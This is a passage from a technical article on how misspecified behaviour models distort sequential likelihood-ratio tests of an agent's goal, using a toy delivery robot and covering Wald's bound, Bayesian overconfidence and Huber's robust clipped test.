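Choi tested the effect of wrong models in simulations of 5,000 runs with 200 observations each, at a nominal error rate of 5%. In one experiment, the tested model predicted normally distributed outcomes and got their mean right, but the true variance was 1.8 times the modeled variance. The rival model predicted a different mean. The drift of −0.17 per observation clearly favored the tested model, but the test rejected that model in 14.1% of runs.

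Wald's root, h, explains this result. In a test of this kind, h is exactly 1/c when outcomes are normal and their true variance is c times the modeled variance. With c = 1.8, the limit is 0.05^(1/1.8), or 19%. Overshoot plausibly explains the gap between 19% and 14.1%.

A stress test in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* shows a larger effect from the same kind of error. With the correct variance, the test raised false alarms in 3.2% of runs at a nominal rate of 5%. The false alarm rate rose to 36.45% when the true variance was twice the modeled one, and to 90.65% when it was four times the modeled one. Underestimating a variance resembles setting β too high in the Boltzmann rule, since both make the model's predicted distribution too concentrated.

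Wald's root does not exist if raising the ratio to any positive power gives it an infinite average. This happened in another of Choi's experiments, where the true distribution had the same variance as the tested model but heavier tails, and the rival model predicted a larger variance. The drift was again negative, at −0.07, and the test rejected the tested model in 19.1% of runs. In 72% of those rejections, a single extreme observation was enough to cross the threshold by itself. The robot's averages are always finite because it has only three actions and no ratio exceeds 30.

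### When the drift turns positive

If the drift is positive, the log of the running product grows without limit, and a one-sided test rejects goal A with probability 1 at every α. The test also rejects with probability 1 when the drift is exactly zero because, as *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* notes, a random walk with zero drift swings ever more widely and eventually exceeds any level, although the expected waiting time is infinite. The only exception is a ratio that never changes. For example, a robot that always waits has a ratio of 1 at every query, so the running product stays at 1 and the test never rejects.

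In one of Choi's simulations, the truth lay midway between the tested model and its rival, so the drift was exactly zero. At a nominal 5% level, the test rejected the tested model within 200 observations in 81.8% of runs.

The drift is also the difference between two KL divergences. Adding and subtracting the log of the true probability gives

drift = E_Q[log(B/A)] = E_Q[log(Q/A)] − E_Q[log(Q/B)] = D(Q‖A) − D(Q‖B),

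where D(Q‖A) is the KL divergence of the true behavior from model A. The drift is positive when model B predicts the robot's behavior better than model A does, even if the robot pursues goal A. For the robot that detours at 5%, the two divergences are 0.04 and 0.23, so the drift is negative.

The drift changes sign when the detour rate rises past about 9.7%. At 12%, the divergence is 0.197 from model A and 0.106 from model B, so the drift is +0.09. This robot still goes on at 58% of queries, almost five times as often as it detours. It is closer to model A in TV distance (0.11, against 0.18 for model B) but closer to model B in KL divergence, because it detours twelve times as often as model A predicts. That discrepancy alone adds 0.30 nats to the divergence from model A.

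*Wald identity* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics equates the expected sum at a stopping time with the drift times the expected number of steps, so we can use it to estimate how soon the wrong rejection comes. The log evidence must reach 4.61 for rejection at the 1% level, which takes about 4.61/0.092, or 50 queries. Overshoot adds roughly a dozen queries. A stricter α delays the wrong rejection but doesn't make it any less certain. At an α of one in a million, it comes after about 150 queries instead of 50.

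### Why very small errors matter

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, measured how sensitive likelihood ratio tests are to wrong models. They began with tests that use a fixed number of observations, where the error probability normally shrinks exponentially as that number grows. They calculated the slowest rate of shrinkage when the true distribution can lie anywhere within a small divergence r of the model. The loss in the rate is proportional to the square root of r, so smaller departures from the model reduce the rate more relative to their size.

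The robot's test is sensitive for a similar reason. A small change in the action probabilities raises the mean ratio in proportion to the change, but raises the KL divergence only in proportion to the square of the change. Suppose the robot detours at 1.44% of queries instead of 1%. The KL divergence from model A is about 0.0009 nats, so even a test designed to tell these two rates apart would need more than 5,000 queries at the 1% level. But the extra detours lower h from 1 to 0.86 and raise the limit on wrong rejections of goal A from 1% to 1.9%.

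A tester might therefore validate model A on thousands of observed choices, find no discrepancy, and still run a test whose error rate is nearly double the guaranteed rate. This does little harm here, since 1.9% is still small. The danger is greater for an action to which model A assigns an even lower probability, because the same undetected error is then larger relative to that probability.

For tests with a fixed number of observations, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also compared a wrong model with an adversary who could shift the observed frequencies by the same divergence after the data were collected. For small divergences, the wrong model did at least as much damage.

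### The two-sided test

Wald's SPRT can also accept goal A, which happens if the running ratio reaches the lower threshold first, so a positive drift does not make a wrong rejection certain at ordinary thresholds. For the robot with a 12% detour rate, with both nominal error rates set to 1%, the test wrongly rejects goal A about 64% of the time.

Stricter thresholds make this worse. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove that if the wrong model reverses the sign of the drift, the error probability tends to 1 as both thresholds move outward. The test runs longer when the thresholds are farther apart, so the running ratio is more likely to follow its drift, which here leads to the wrong verdict. With nominal error rates of one in a million on both sides, the robot's test wrongly rejects goal A about 87% of the time.

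A wrong model can slow the test down even if the drift keeps its correct sign. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that the usual estimate of the waiting time still holds to first order when divided by the size of the true drift. With thresholds at 1%, the estimate is about 13 queries to accept goal A when model A is right, and about 25 when the robot detours at 5%. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) notes that under a large enough mismatch an SPRT can need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size, and warns that sequential tests do not reliably indicate such a mismatch.

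Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also give a formula for how fast the SPRT's error shrinks when the drift keeps its sign, but this formula cannot be right in general. It makes the chance of wrongly rejecting goal A depend on how an agent with goal B would truly behave, but the test uses only the two models and the choices of the robot at hand, which pursues goal A.

For the robot that detours at 5%, if model B correctly describes agents with goal B, the formula gives an error proportional to α^1.23, which would be safer than the nominal rate, but Wald's root gives α^0.34. The mistake probably comes from a step in the proof in *Error Exponent Sensitivity of Sequential Probability Ratio Testing*, a shorter paper by the same two researchers. The step replaces a random quantity inside an exponential with its typical value, but wrong rejections come from atypical runs.

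The robot's test cannot run forever, although a wrong model could conceivably keep an SPRT between its thresholds indefinitely. Three detours in a row multiply the ratio by 27,000, and the upper threshold of 100 is only 10,000 times the lower threshold of 0.01, so three detours in a row end the test whatever the ratio was before them. If the robot detours at 5% of queries, every block of three queries has at least a 0.0125% chance of ending the test, so the probability that it is still running shrinks geometrically.

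Wijsman (1971), in *Exponentially Bounded Stopping Time of Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Composite Hypotheses*, proves a similar result, under certain conditions, for hypotheses that contain many distributions. The true distribution need not belong to either hypothesis. He calls a distribution "obstructive" if the chance that the test is still running does not shrink geometrically with the number of observations. In a test of a normal population's variance with unknown mean, the only obstructive distributions put half the probability on each of two points a particular distance apart. The robot that always waits is a simpler example, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Apart from such special cases, an SPRT with a wrong model still reaches a verdict, but that verdict may be wrong.

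Kharin and Chernov (2014), in *An Approach to Robustness Evaluation for Sequential Testing under Functional Distortions*, ask how large the SPRT's error can become under a small distortion of any shape. They allow the log likelihood ratio to have any distribution within L1 distance ε (twice the TV distance) of its distribution under the tested hypothesis. The worst distortion takes probability ε/2 from the lowest log ratios, which favor the tested hypothesis most, and moves it to a single value equal to the distance between the two thresholds. One observation with this value causes rejection whatever the running ratio was before it.

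Within a TV distance of 0.04 from model A, the robot could take an action that immediately ends the test, instead of going on, at 4% of queries. With both nominal rates at 1%, the robot must go on at least nine times before the test accepts goal A. The chance that it does so before taking the action that ends the test is at most (0.65/0.69)^9, or 58%, so the worst-case error is at least 41%. The robot with the charging habit is also at a TV distance of 0.04 from model A, but a detour multiplies its ratio by only 30, so the test's error stays below 20%.

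Kharin and Chernov's worst case is pessimistic for the robot, since none of its three actions has so large a ratio. It is more realistic for an agent with thousands of possible actions, some of them almost impossible under the tested model. A one-sided test would do even worse, because such an action would eventually occur and cause rejection with probability 1. Kharin and Chernov also study a trimmed SPRT that limits each log ratio, which is related to Huber's clipped test.

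### When the robot repeats itself

Everything so far assumed independent choices. A robot could instead make its first choice according to model A and then repeat it forever. At each query, it has a 69% chance of going on, a 30% chance of waiting and a 1% chance of detouring. These are model A's probabilities, so the mean ratio at each query, taken on its own, is 1.

If the first choice is to go on, the running product shrinks toward 0. If it is to wait, the product stays at 1. If it is to detour, the product is 30 after one query, 900 after two and 24 million after five, so the test eventually rejects goal A, however small α is. The chance of a wrong rejection is therefore 1%, the probability that the first choice is a detour. For α = 0.000001, that is ten thousand times the guaranteed rate.

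The guarantee requires a mean ratio of at most 1 given the earlier choices, and it fails here because the next ratio after one detour is certain to be 30. The failure also shows in the expected value of the running product, which is 1 after one query, 9.5 after two and about 243,000 after five. Choi's condition for the guarantee also applies to the mean ratio given the past, so it excludes this robot.

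Less extreme repetition can also push the error rate above its nominal level, as it does for the earlier robot that makes a fresh choice only at every tenth query. Each block of ten identical actions raises the original ratio to the tenth power. Since the mean of the original ratio under model A is 1, Wald's root for whole blocks is exactly 1/10. At a nominal 1%, the limit on the rate of wrong rejections is then 0.01^0.1, or 63%. The actual rate is about 9%, because one block of detours takes the ratio far past the threshold. Lowering α to one in a million only reduces it to about 6%.

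A longer record of the agent's behavior usually helps when the data are noisy, but not if it contains the same choice many times. This may happen when a language model agent rereads its own reasoning.

### When the tester chooses the queries

A tester can often choose the situations in which to observe the agent. The natural choice is the situation where the two models differ most, because evidence against goal A grows fastest there if goal A is false. If model A is right in every situation, the test's error guarantee holds even when the tester chooses each situation based on what the agent has done so far.

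Choi simulated this with a rule that favored the inputs with the largest log ratios so far and tried a random input 20% of the time. When the rival model was right, the average log evidence after 200 observations was 52.19 nats, compared with 34.65 nats for random inputs. When the tested model was right, the test rejected it in 3.1% of runs, at a nominal error rate of 5%. Those runs do not show what happens when the tested model is wrong.

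In that case, active querying can make matters worse. The models often differ most where model A gives some action a tiny probability, because the likelihood ratio for that action is then huge. Tiny probabilities are also the hardest to check, so the tester ends up making most of its queries where an unnoticed error would affect the result most.

Suppose the tester can observe the robot with a light load, as before, or with a full load. A detour with a full load delays more parcels, so model A's probability of a detour falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and its probability of going on rises accordingly, while model B stays the same. As in the earlier example with these numbers, the growth rate rises from 0.80 to 1.49 nats per query, so a tester who wants fast results will always choose the full load.

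But the old charging routine has nothing to do with parcels. If it makes the robot detour at 5% of queries under either load, the numbers change as follows:

| | Light load | Full load |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a detour | 30 | 300 |
| Drift at a 5% detour rate | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Limit on wrong rejection at α = 1% | 20% | 71% |
| Detour rate at which the drift changes sign | 9.7% | 6.2% |

Active querying can turn a negative drift into a positive one. For a robot that detours at 8% of queries, the drift is −0.07 with a light load and +0.11 with a full one. If full loads come up by chance at one query in ten, the average drift for a passive tester is −0.05, and the evidence against goal A eventually fades. A tester who always asks for a full load will reject goal A with certainty, after about 42 queries by the first-order estimate.

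A rule that uses past log ratios to choose situations, like the one in Choi's simulation, adds a further risk because it returns to the situations that have produced the most evidence against the tested model. Those situations are informative if goal A is false, but if goal A is true and the policy model is wrong, they tend to be the ones where the policy model fails most badly.

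## How a test can be confident and wrong

A likelihood ratio measures only how well one model fits the agent's behavior relative to another. If the behavior fits neither model, the ratio can still grow past 100 or 1,000, and the test then rejects one model in favor of the other. When both models are about equally wrong, which one the test favors is a matter of chance, but the evidence looks as strong as it would if the favored model were correct.

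### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and two models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Each model starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior probability, the model's probability given the tosses. Because the starting probabilities are equal, the ratio of the posterior probabilities equals the likelihood ratio, so the example applies directly to a test of two goals.

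Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 model against the 0.4 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and a surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails gives one model more than 99% of the posterior probability. A fair coin's surplus is zero on average, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses it is about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1.

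Moderate posteriors therefore become rare as the number of tosses grows. For an even number of tosses, both posteriors stay between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within 5 of half the tosses. Yang and Zhu calculate that this happens in 27.2% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, 8.8% of datasets of 10,000, 2.8% of datasets of 100,000 and 0.9% of datasets of a million. In the limit, the posterior of the 0.4 model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although the data contain no information in favor of either model.

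Adjustable parameters do not prevent a test from being confident and wrong if the best-fitting versions of the two models still make different predictions. Yang and Zhu describe a milder problem when those versions make the same predictions. Suppose one model assumes that an accurate balance reads too low by some unknown amount, and the other assumes that it reads too high. Both fit best with a bias of zero. The posterior probability of each model can then fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the dataset, and extreme values become more common if the models understate the measurement error.

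An exact tie is a special case, but a near tie causes similar trouble. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". If the models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the 0.42 model is closer to the fair coin and eventually wins. At 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model still gets more than 99% support in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

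### The coin as a sequential test

Suppose a tester tosses the fair coin until the odds reach 99 to 1 for either the 0.4 model or the 0.6 model. A surplus of 11 gives odds of 86 to 1 and a surplus of 12 gives about 130 to 1, so the test always stops at a surplus of 12. By symmetry, the test favors each model half the time.

The test takes 144 tosses on average. If the surplus is s, the next toss makes it s + 1 or s − 1 with equal chance, and the average of (s + 1)² and (s − 1)² is s² + 1. The squared surplus therefore grows by 1 per toss on average, and it equals 12² = 144 when the test stops.

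If the coin had one of the two biases, the test would need only about 59 tosses and would pick the wrong model in 0.8% of runs. That is 130 right verdicts for every wrong one, which matches the odds, but when the coin is fair, the same odds don't measure how reliable the verdict is.

Lowering α does not help. With thresholds of a million to one, the test stops at a surplus of 35, after 1,225 tosses on average, with odds of about 1.5 million to 1, but each model still wins half the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a common Bayesian remedy for wrong models, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1 to weaken the evidence. In a test of two fixed models, this only raises the threshold. With a power of 1/2, for example, the test reaches a threshold of 99 when the original likelihood ratio reaches 9,801, and the winner is still a matter of chance.

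More data does not help either, because the data contain no signal to find. Jewson notes that the effect of a badly chosen prior usually fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. A sequential test also stops at the first strong result, so it may never reach the sample size at which the data would favor the better model. For example, when a test with thresholds of 99 to 1 compares models that put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, and the coin is fair, it stops after about 170 tosses on average and picks the worse model in about 37% of runs.

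A similar tie occurs for the robot at a detour rate of about 9.7%, where its drift is zero. At that rate, Wald's test rejects goal A in nearly half of all runs, even with both nominal error rates set to 1%.

### Why the final e-value says nothing about fit

A sequential test stops as soon as the evidence crosses the threshold, so the threshold and the size of the last step largely determine the final e-value. In the coin test, the final e-value is always 130. *Fading Boundaries* contrasts this with a test of fixed size, where a result far beyond the threshold is more convincing than one just past it. In Wald's test, the only remaining sign of misfit is the number of observations, and it is a weak sign. The test takes more than 144 tosses in 37% of runs with a fair coin, compared with 3% of runs with a coin that has one of the modeled biases. But many runs with a fair coin are short and look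 normal.

Even without a stopping rule, the ratio would not measure how well a model fits the data. Two runs can both end with a surplus of 12 heads but fit the 0.6 model very differently. In one, the coin lands heads 12 times in a row, which is 8.9 times as probable under the 0.6 model as under a fair coin. In the other, the test ends after 156 heads and 144 tails, a sequence that is 40 times as probable under a fair coin as under the 0.6 model. The e-value against the 0.4 model is 130 in both runs because the calculation does not include the fair coin.

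Forcing a choice between the two models hides this problem. Suppose the tester instead runs two one-sided tests at the 1% level, one of each model with the other as its rival, and lets both continue. Each test rejects its model when the surplus reaches 12 in the rival's favor. A fair coin's surplus has zero drift, so it eventually reaches both levels, and the tests reject both models with probability 1. After the first rejection, the surplus must move back by 24 to produce the second, which takes more than about 1,270 further tosses in half of all runs. Wald's test would have stopped at the first rejection and accepted the other model. A Bayesian comparison also hides the misfit, because the two posteriors must add up to 1, so evidence against one model counts for the other.

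Yang and Zhu point out that the statistician David Cox's test, which treats each model in turn as the null hypothesis, should reject all the models in such cases. The pair of one-sided tests is less reliable, because if one model is clearly closer to the truth, the drift is toward that model and its test may never reject it, however badly it fits. A test designed to reject every candidate goal needs an alternative hypothesis broader than the other candidate.

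### Where the overconfidence comes from

Published research also contains confident choices that would change with a fresh sample. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reexamined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 resamples of the data. In 35% of the resamples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level in different resamples. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people, the original analysis gave a probability of 1.00 that speech input enters through one region, but some resamples conclusively supported a different region.

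To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies between datasets. The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which each model's likelihood is averaged over its unknown parameters. For two linear regressions that assume the same error variance σ², while the true error variance is σ*², they find

variance = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ · (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

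Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' best approximations to the true average outcomes, and H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's predictions. The squared distance between the matrices measures how much of their flexibility the models do not share. Overconfidence is therefore likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, each has flexibility the other lacks, and both underestimate how variable the data are.

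When both models are wrong, the log ratio can swing more widely if the models differ more. In the coin example, with models of 0.4 and 0.6, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 12.8 after 1,000 tosses. With models of 0.49 and 0.51, it would be 1.3, and a typical result would be odds of only 3.5 to 1. Queries chosen for quick verdicts also allow wide swings, because the models disagree strongly on them.

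The other two causes probably have counterparts in goal tests. A tester who fits a separate choice rule for each goal gives each model its own flexibility, and one who sets β too high underestimates the variability in the agent's behavior.

The formula depends directly only on how the models differ from each other and on the error variances, not on how wrong the models are. Oelrich and colleagues add that badly wrong models have more room to differ, since they can err in opposite directions.

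A simple way to check a sequential test, suggested by resampling, is to run it again from the start. Two independent runs with the fair coin end in opposite verdicts half the time. With a coin that had one of the modeled biases, they would do so only about 1.5% of the time. But the check does not detect a systematic error. If a faulty gauge keeps sending a robot to the charger, the robot will fail the test of goal A repeatedly.

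### The defense that the test finds the closest model

One response is that every model is wrong, so a test should select the less wrong one. The likelihood ratio does this in the long run, because its drift favors the model closer to the truth in KL divergence. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (Marrelec and Giron, 2024) shows that this also holds for models with unknown parameters, under certain conditions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a much more general result. For independent observations from one distribution, the posterior concentrates near the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, if the prior puts enough probability near that model and the set of candidates is not too complex.

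*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) defends likelihood ratios with fixed thresholds on the grounds that, if one model is closer to the truth, the chance of strong evidence for the other tends to zero as the sample grows.

A conventional test of fixed size can do much worse. In one example, a coin lands heads 65% of the time, and the two models give heads probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. The 0.75 model is slightly closer, but a test that takes it as the null hypothesis at the 5% level rejects it with a probability that tends to 1 as the sample grows. The log ratio favors the 0.75 model by only 0.021 per toss on average, compared with the 0.131 expected if that model were right. A conventional test adjusts its threshold to the sample size, so with enough data it detects this shortfall and rejects the 0.75 model in favor of the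 0.5 model, which fits even worse.

A sequential goal test avoids this failure because its threshold is fixed. But the guarantee that Dennis and colleagues describe applies to a sample size chosen in advance, whereas a sequential test stops when the evidence first crosses the threshold. For their coin, a one-sided sequential test of the 0.75 model at a nominal 5% can wrongly reject up to about 64% of the time, a limit that comes from Wald's root and does not shrink with more data.

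Even when the sample size is fixed in advance, the error can rise with sample size before it falls. A small sample rarely produces strong evidence for either model, including the worse one. The approximation in Dennis and colleagues' paper, applied to the fair coin with models of 0.42 and 0.6, gives a peak at about 620 tosses, where about 15% of datasets strongly favor the worse model.

If the models are equally close, the test picks each one half the time. Dennis and colleagues consider this sensible, since neither model is better. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict more of the same data, but someone who tests goals usually wants to know what the agent will do in new situations. Two models that predict its past choices equally well can make completely different predictions for those situations.

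The KL-closest model may also belong to the wrong goal, as it does for the robot that pursues goal A but detours at 12% of queries. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, remark that this model is often of no interest in itself. It is not useful for identifying the robot's goal, but it can be useful for some related tasks. In linear regression with a fixed error variance, for example, it also has the smallest squared prediction error.

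The exact probability of a rare action can also change which model is closest, as in the example of the robot's light and full loads. Jewson attributes this sensitivity to the way a model is penalized for an observed outcome. The penalty is minus the log of the probability the model gave that outcome, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Convergence can also be slow, or fail when there are many candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted regression models of increasing complexity to data in which about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the rest scattered around it. The models assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The best model was simple and had substantial prior probability, yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models that predicted badly. The more wrong models there are, the more likely it is that one of them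 happens to fit the data so far. A tester who compares thousands of possible goals might therefore have this problem, although it does not arise with two fixed models that clearly differ in KL divergence.

### Three readings of a rejection

When a test rejects goal A, the agent may have another goal. It may also have goal A but follow a different choice rule from the one in the policy model. Or it may have no goal of the kind the test assumes, for example because it acts at random or follows a fixed timetable. The three robots below would all fail the test of goal A.

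| Robot | Goes on | Waits | Detours | Evidence against goal A per query (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has goal B and follows model B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Has goal A, but its gauge is stuck near empty | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Has no goal and picks an action at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The robot with the stuck gauge behaves exactly like the robot with goal B, so queries in this situation can never tell them apart. Evidence against goal A grows fastest for the random robot, and a tester who considers only two goals will conclude that it wants to keep its battery charged. A second one-sided test, of goal B against goal A, would not reveal the mistake. Even a test designed to distinguish the random robot from model B would need nearly 500 queries at the 1% level, because their behavior is so similar.

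Yang and Zhu study a similar problem in biology. To infer how species are related, biologists combine a family tree with a model of how DNA changes over time. They want to know the tree, which corresponds to the goal in a goal test, and the model of DNA change corresponds to the policy model.

In one simulation, the true evolutionary tree was among the candidates, but the analysis wrongly assumed that all DNA positions change at the same rate. With 1,000 positions, the true tree got a posterior probability below 1% in 8.3% of datasets. With 10,000 positions, that share rose to 25.0%, and a wrong tree got more than 99% in 16.6% of datasets. The true tree would have the highest posterior probability given enough data, but over this range more data made confident errors more common.

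In another simulation, none of the candidate trees was true. The four species had all branched from a single point, while every candidate split them into two pairs. This resembles testing an agent that has none of the assumed goals. Yang and Zhu's theory predicts that, with enough data, one of the three candidates will get almost all the support, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Their simulations confirmed this.

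An obvious remedy is to add the missing possibility to the list. Biologists have proposed giving the single-point tree some prior probability, which resolves the paradox. Yang and Zhu object that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the result becomes very sensitive to the prior. The remedy is also harder to apply to goals, because "no goal" can describe many patterns of behavior. A model of random choice would cover the random robot but not one that visits the charger at every third query on a timetable.

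A tester can change the situation to distinguish between explanations that the original record leaves open. If the tester lets the battery run low, a robot that wants to keep it charged should detour much more often, while the robot with goal A and a stuck gauge and the random robot will behave as before. Replacing the gauge should then bring the robot with goal A back to about one detour in a hundred queries, while the random robot still detours a third of the time. These inferences also depend on assumptions about how each robot chooses, because a robot with goal B and a stuck gauge would not respond to a low battery either.

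## Huber's clipped test and the least favorable pair

Much of the trouble with the robot's test comes from the 1% probability that model A assigns to a detour. The tester cannot know this probability precisely, and a small error in it can invalidate the test's error guarantee. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, showed how to design a test that allows for such errors.

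Huber required that a small minority of observations never override the evidence of the majority. An ordinary likelihood ratio test fails this requirement, and the obvious remedy is to clip each observation's likelihood ratio at a lower and an upper bound. Huber worked out where to set the bounds and proved that the resulting test has the best possible worst-case error rates.

The tester first replaces each model with a neighborhood, a set of distributions close to that model, and then looks for the two distributions, one from each neighborhood, that are hardest to tell apart. These are the least favorable pair, and the robust test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between them.

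### Two kinds of neighborhood

Huber used two definitions of a neighborhood. The contamination neighborhood of model A with radius ε contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)·A + ε·H,

where H can be any distribution at all. The agent follows model A at most queries, but at a share ε of them something else picks the action. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to check: every action must have at least 1 − ε times its probability under model A. At a radius of 0.05, the robot must go on at 65.55% of queries or more, wait at 28.5% or more and detour at 0.95% or more.

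The TV neighborhood of radius ε contains every distribution within TV distance ε of model A. It includes the whole contamination neighborhood of the same radius, because replacing a share ε of the choices changes the probability of any event by at most ε. It also includes distributions outside the contamination neighborhood. The robot that goes on at 65% of queries, waits at 30% and detours at 5% is only 0.04 from model A in TV distance, but it goes on slightly too rarely to be in the contamination neighborhood of radius 0.05. The radius would have to be about 0.058 to include it. A robot that never detours can be as close as 0.01 to model A in TV distance, but no contamination share below 100% produces it, because some of model A's own detours always remain.

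Contamination describes an agent that follows the model except on occasional queries, as when the old charging routine takes over at 4% of them. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021), a survey of the field, considers this assumption too optimistic for most applications, where the model is moderately wrong about every observation. A wrong β produces this kind of error. If the robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.66 instead of 1, its behavior is only about 0.08 from model A in TV distance, but a contamination share of about 12% is needed to account for it.

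The tester puts a neighborhood around model B in the same way. The two neighborhoods must not overlap, or some behavior would belong to both hypotheses and no test could classify it. For the robot, the radius must therefore be below 0.145 for TV and below about 0.22 for contamination. Choosing a radius below these limits is a separate problem, and the example uses 0.05 throughout.

### Finding the clipping points

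To make the two models as hard to distinguish as possible, one should change the probabilities of the actions whose ratios are most extreme. Take TV neighborhoods, and an action x that is much more probable under model B. Suppose we add an amount t to its probability in model A and subtract t from its probability in model B. Its ratio becomes (B(x) − t)/(A(x) + t), and this equals a chosen cap c″ when

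t = (B(x) − c″·A(x)) / (1 + c″).

Each neighborhood allows us to move a total of ε. The upper clipping point is therefore the cap at which the amounts add up to exactly that:

Σ (B(x) − c″·A(x)) / (1 + c″) = ε, summed over actions with a ratio above c″.

The probability added to model A has to come from somewhere, and it does most to hide the difference if it comes from the actions with the lowest ratios. The same reasoning gives the lower clipping point c′:

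Σ (c′·A(x) − B(x)) / (1 + c′) = ε, summed over actions with a ratio below c′.

A lower cap or a higher floor requires more movement, so each equation has only one solution. A computer can find it by trial and error even for an agent with thousands of actions.

For the robot, only the detour has a high ratio, so the first equation is (0.30 − 0.01c″)/(1 + c″) = 0.05, which gives c″ = 0.25/0.06, or about 4.17. Only going on has a low ratio, so the second is (0.69c′ − 0.40)/(1 + c′) = 0.05, which gives c′ = 0.45/0.64, or about 0.703. The test in effect moves five percentage points of probability from going on to the detour in model A, and five points from the detour to going on in model B. The resulting distributions, A* and B*, are the least favorable pair.

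With contamination neighborhoods, all probabilities in both models first shrink by the factor 1 − ε, which leaves their ratios unchanged. That frees a share ε in each model. In model A the free share goes to the actions with the highest ratios, and in model B to those with the lowest. The equations become

Σ (B(x)/c″ − A(x)) = ε/(1 − ε), summed over actions with a ratio above c″, and

Σ (c′·A(x) − B(x)) = ε/(1 − ε), summed over actions with a ratio below c′.

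With ε = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.0526. The robot's clipping points are then 0.30/0.0626, or about 4.79, and 0.4526/0.69, or about 0.656.

| | Goes on | Waits | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratio B/A | 0.58 | 1 | 30 |
| TV: A* | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| TV: B* | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| TV: ratio B*/A* | 0.70 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Contamination: A* | 0.6555 | 0.285 | 0.0595 |
| Contamination: B* | 0.43 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
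| Contamination: ratio B*/A* | 0.656 | 1 | 4.79 |

In both cases the ratio of the pair is the original ratio, clipped:

B*(x)/A*(x) = max(c′, min(c″, B(x)/A(x))).

An action such as waiting, whose ratio already lies between the clipping points, keeps that ratio. If the contamination neighborhoods for the two goals have different radii, ε_A and ε_B, even the unclipped ratios are multiplied by the constant (1 − ε_B)/(1 − ε_A).

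Without clipping, two detours in a row take the product from 1 to 900. With clipping, it takes four detours to pass 100 with the TV pair and three with the contamination pair. The cap also applies to actions to which model A assigns almost no probability. In Kharin and Chernov's worst case, one such action ended the test immediately, but with clipping it raises the product no more than a detour does. The lower clipping point prevents the opposite error, in which an action to which model B wrongly assigns zero probability sets the product to zero and no later evidence can lead the test to reject goal A.

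The worst-case robot in the contamination neighborhood behaves plausibly. Under A*, it follows model A at 95% of queries and heads for the charger at the other 5%, which is the old charging routine at a slightly higher rate. Fauß and colleagues see the same pattern in examples with continuous data, where the most harmful outliers are ordinary-looking values that resemble data from the other hypothesis. A tester who screens the record for bizarre actions would therefore miss the most misleading ones.

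Clipping reduces the weight of unusual actions in the test, but Huber remarks that this discordant minority may be a prime source of information for improving the model. A tester who investigates the robot's unexpected detours might discover the charging routine.

### The charging habit under the clipped test

For the robot that detours at 5% of queries, the TV pair's ratio lowers the mean from 2.18 to

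0.65 × 0.703 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 4.17 = 0.97.

This is below 1, so the guarantee holds again. The contamination pair also gives a mean of 0.97, even though this robot lies just outside the contamination neighborhood.

As in the ordinary test, the guarantee depends only on how often the robot goes on compared with how often it detours. The ordinary test requires it to go on at least 69 times as often as it detours. Clipping lowers this multiple to 0.64/0.06, or about 10.7, with the TV pair and to about 11 with the contamination pair. Both versions therefore cover the robot with the 5% detour rate, which goes on 13 times as often as it detours. They also cover every behavior that the ordinary test covers.

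Clipping raises Wald's root for this robot from 0.34 to about 1.19, which lowers the limit on wrong rejections at a nominal 1% from 20% to about 0.4%. If the robot behaves exactly like the TV neighborhood's A*, with detours at 6% of queries, the limit is about 31% for the ordinary test and 1% for the clipped test, because the clipped test's mean ratio is then exactly 1.

### Why this pair is the worst case

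Checking one robot proves nothing about the others in the neighborhood, so Huber's proof compares how large the clipped ratio tends to be under different behaviors. For any level t above c′ and no higher than c″, the probability that the next action's clipped ratio is at least t is highest under A* among all distributions in the neighborhood of model A.

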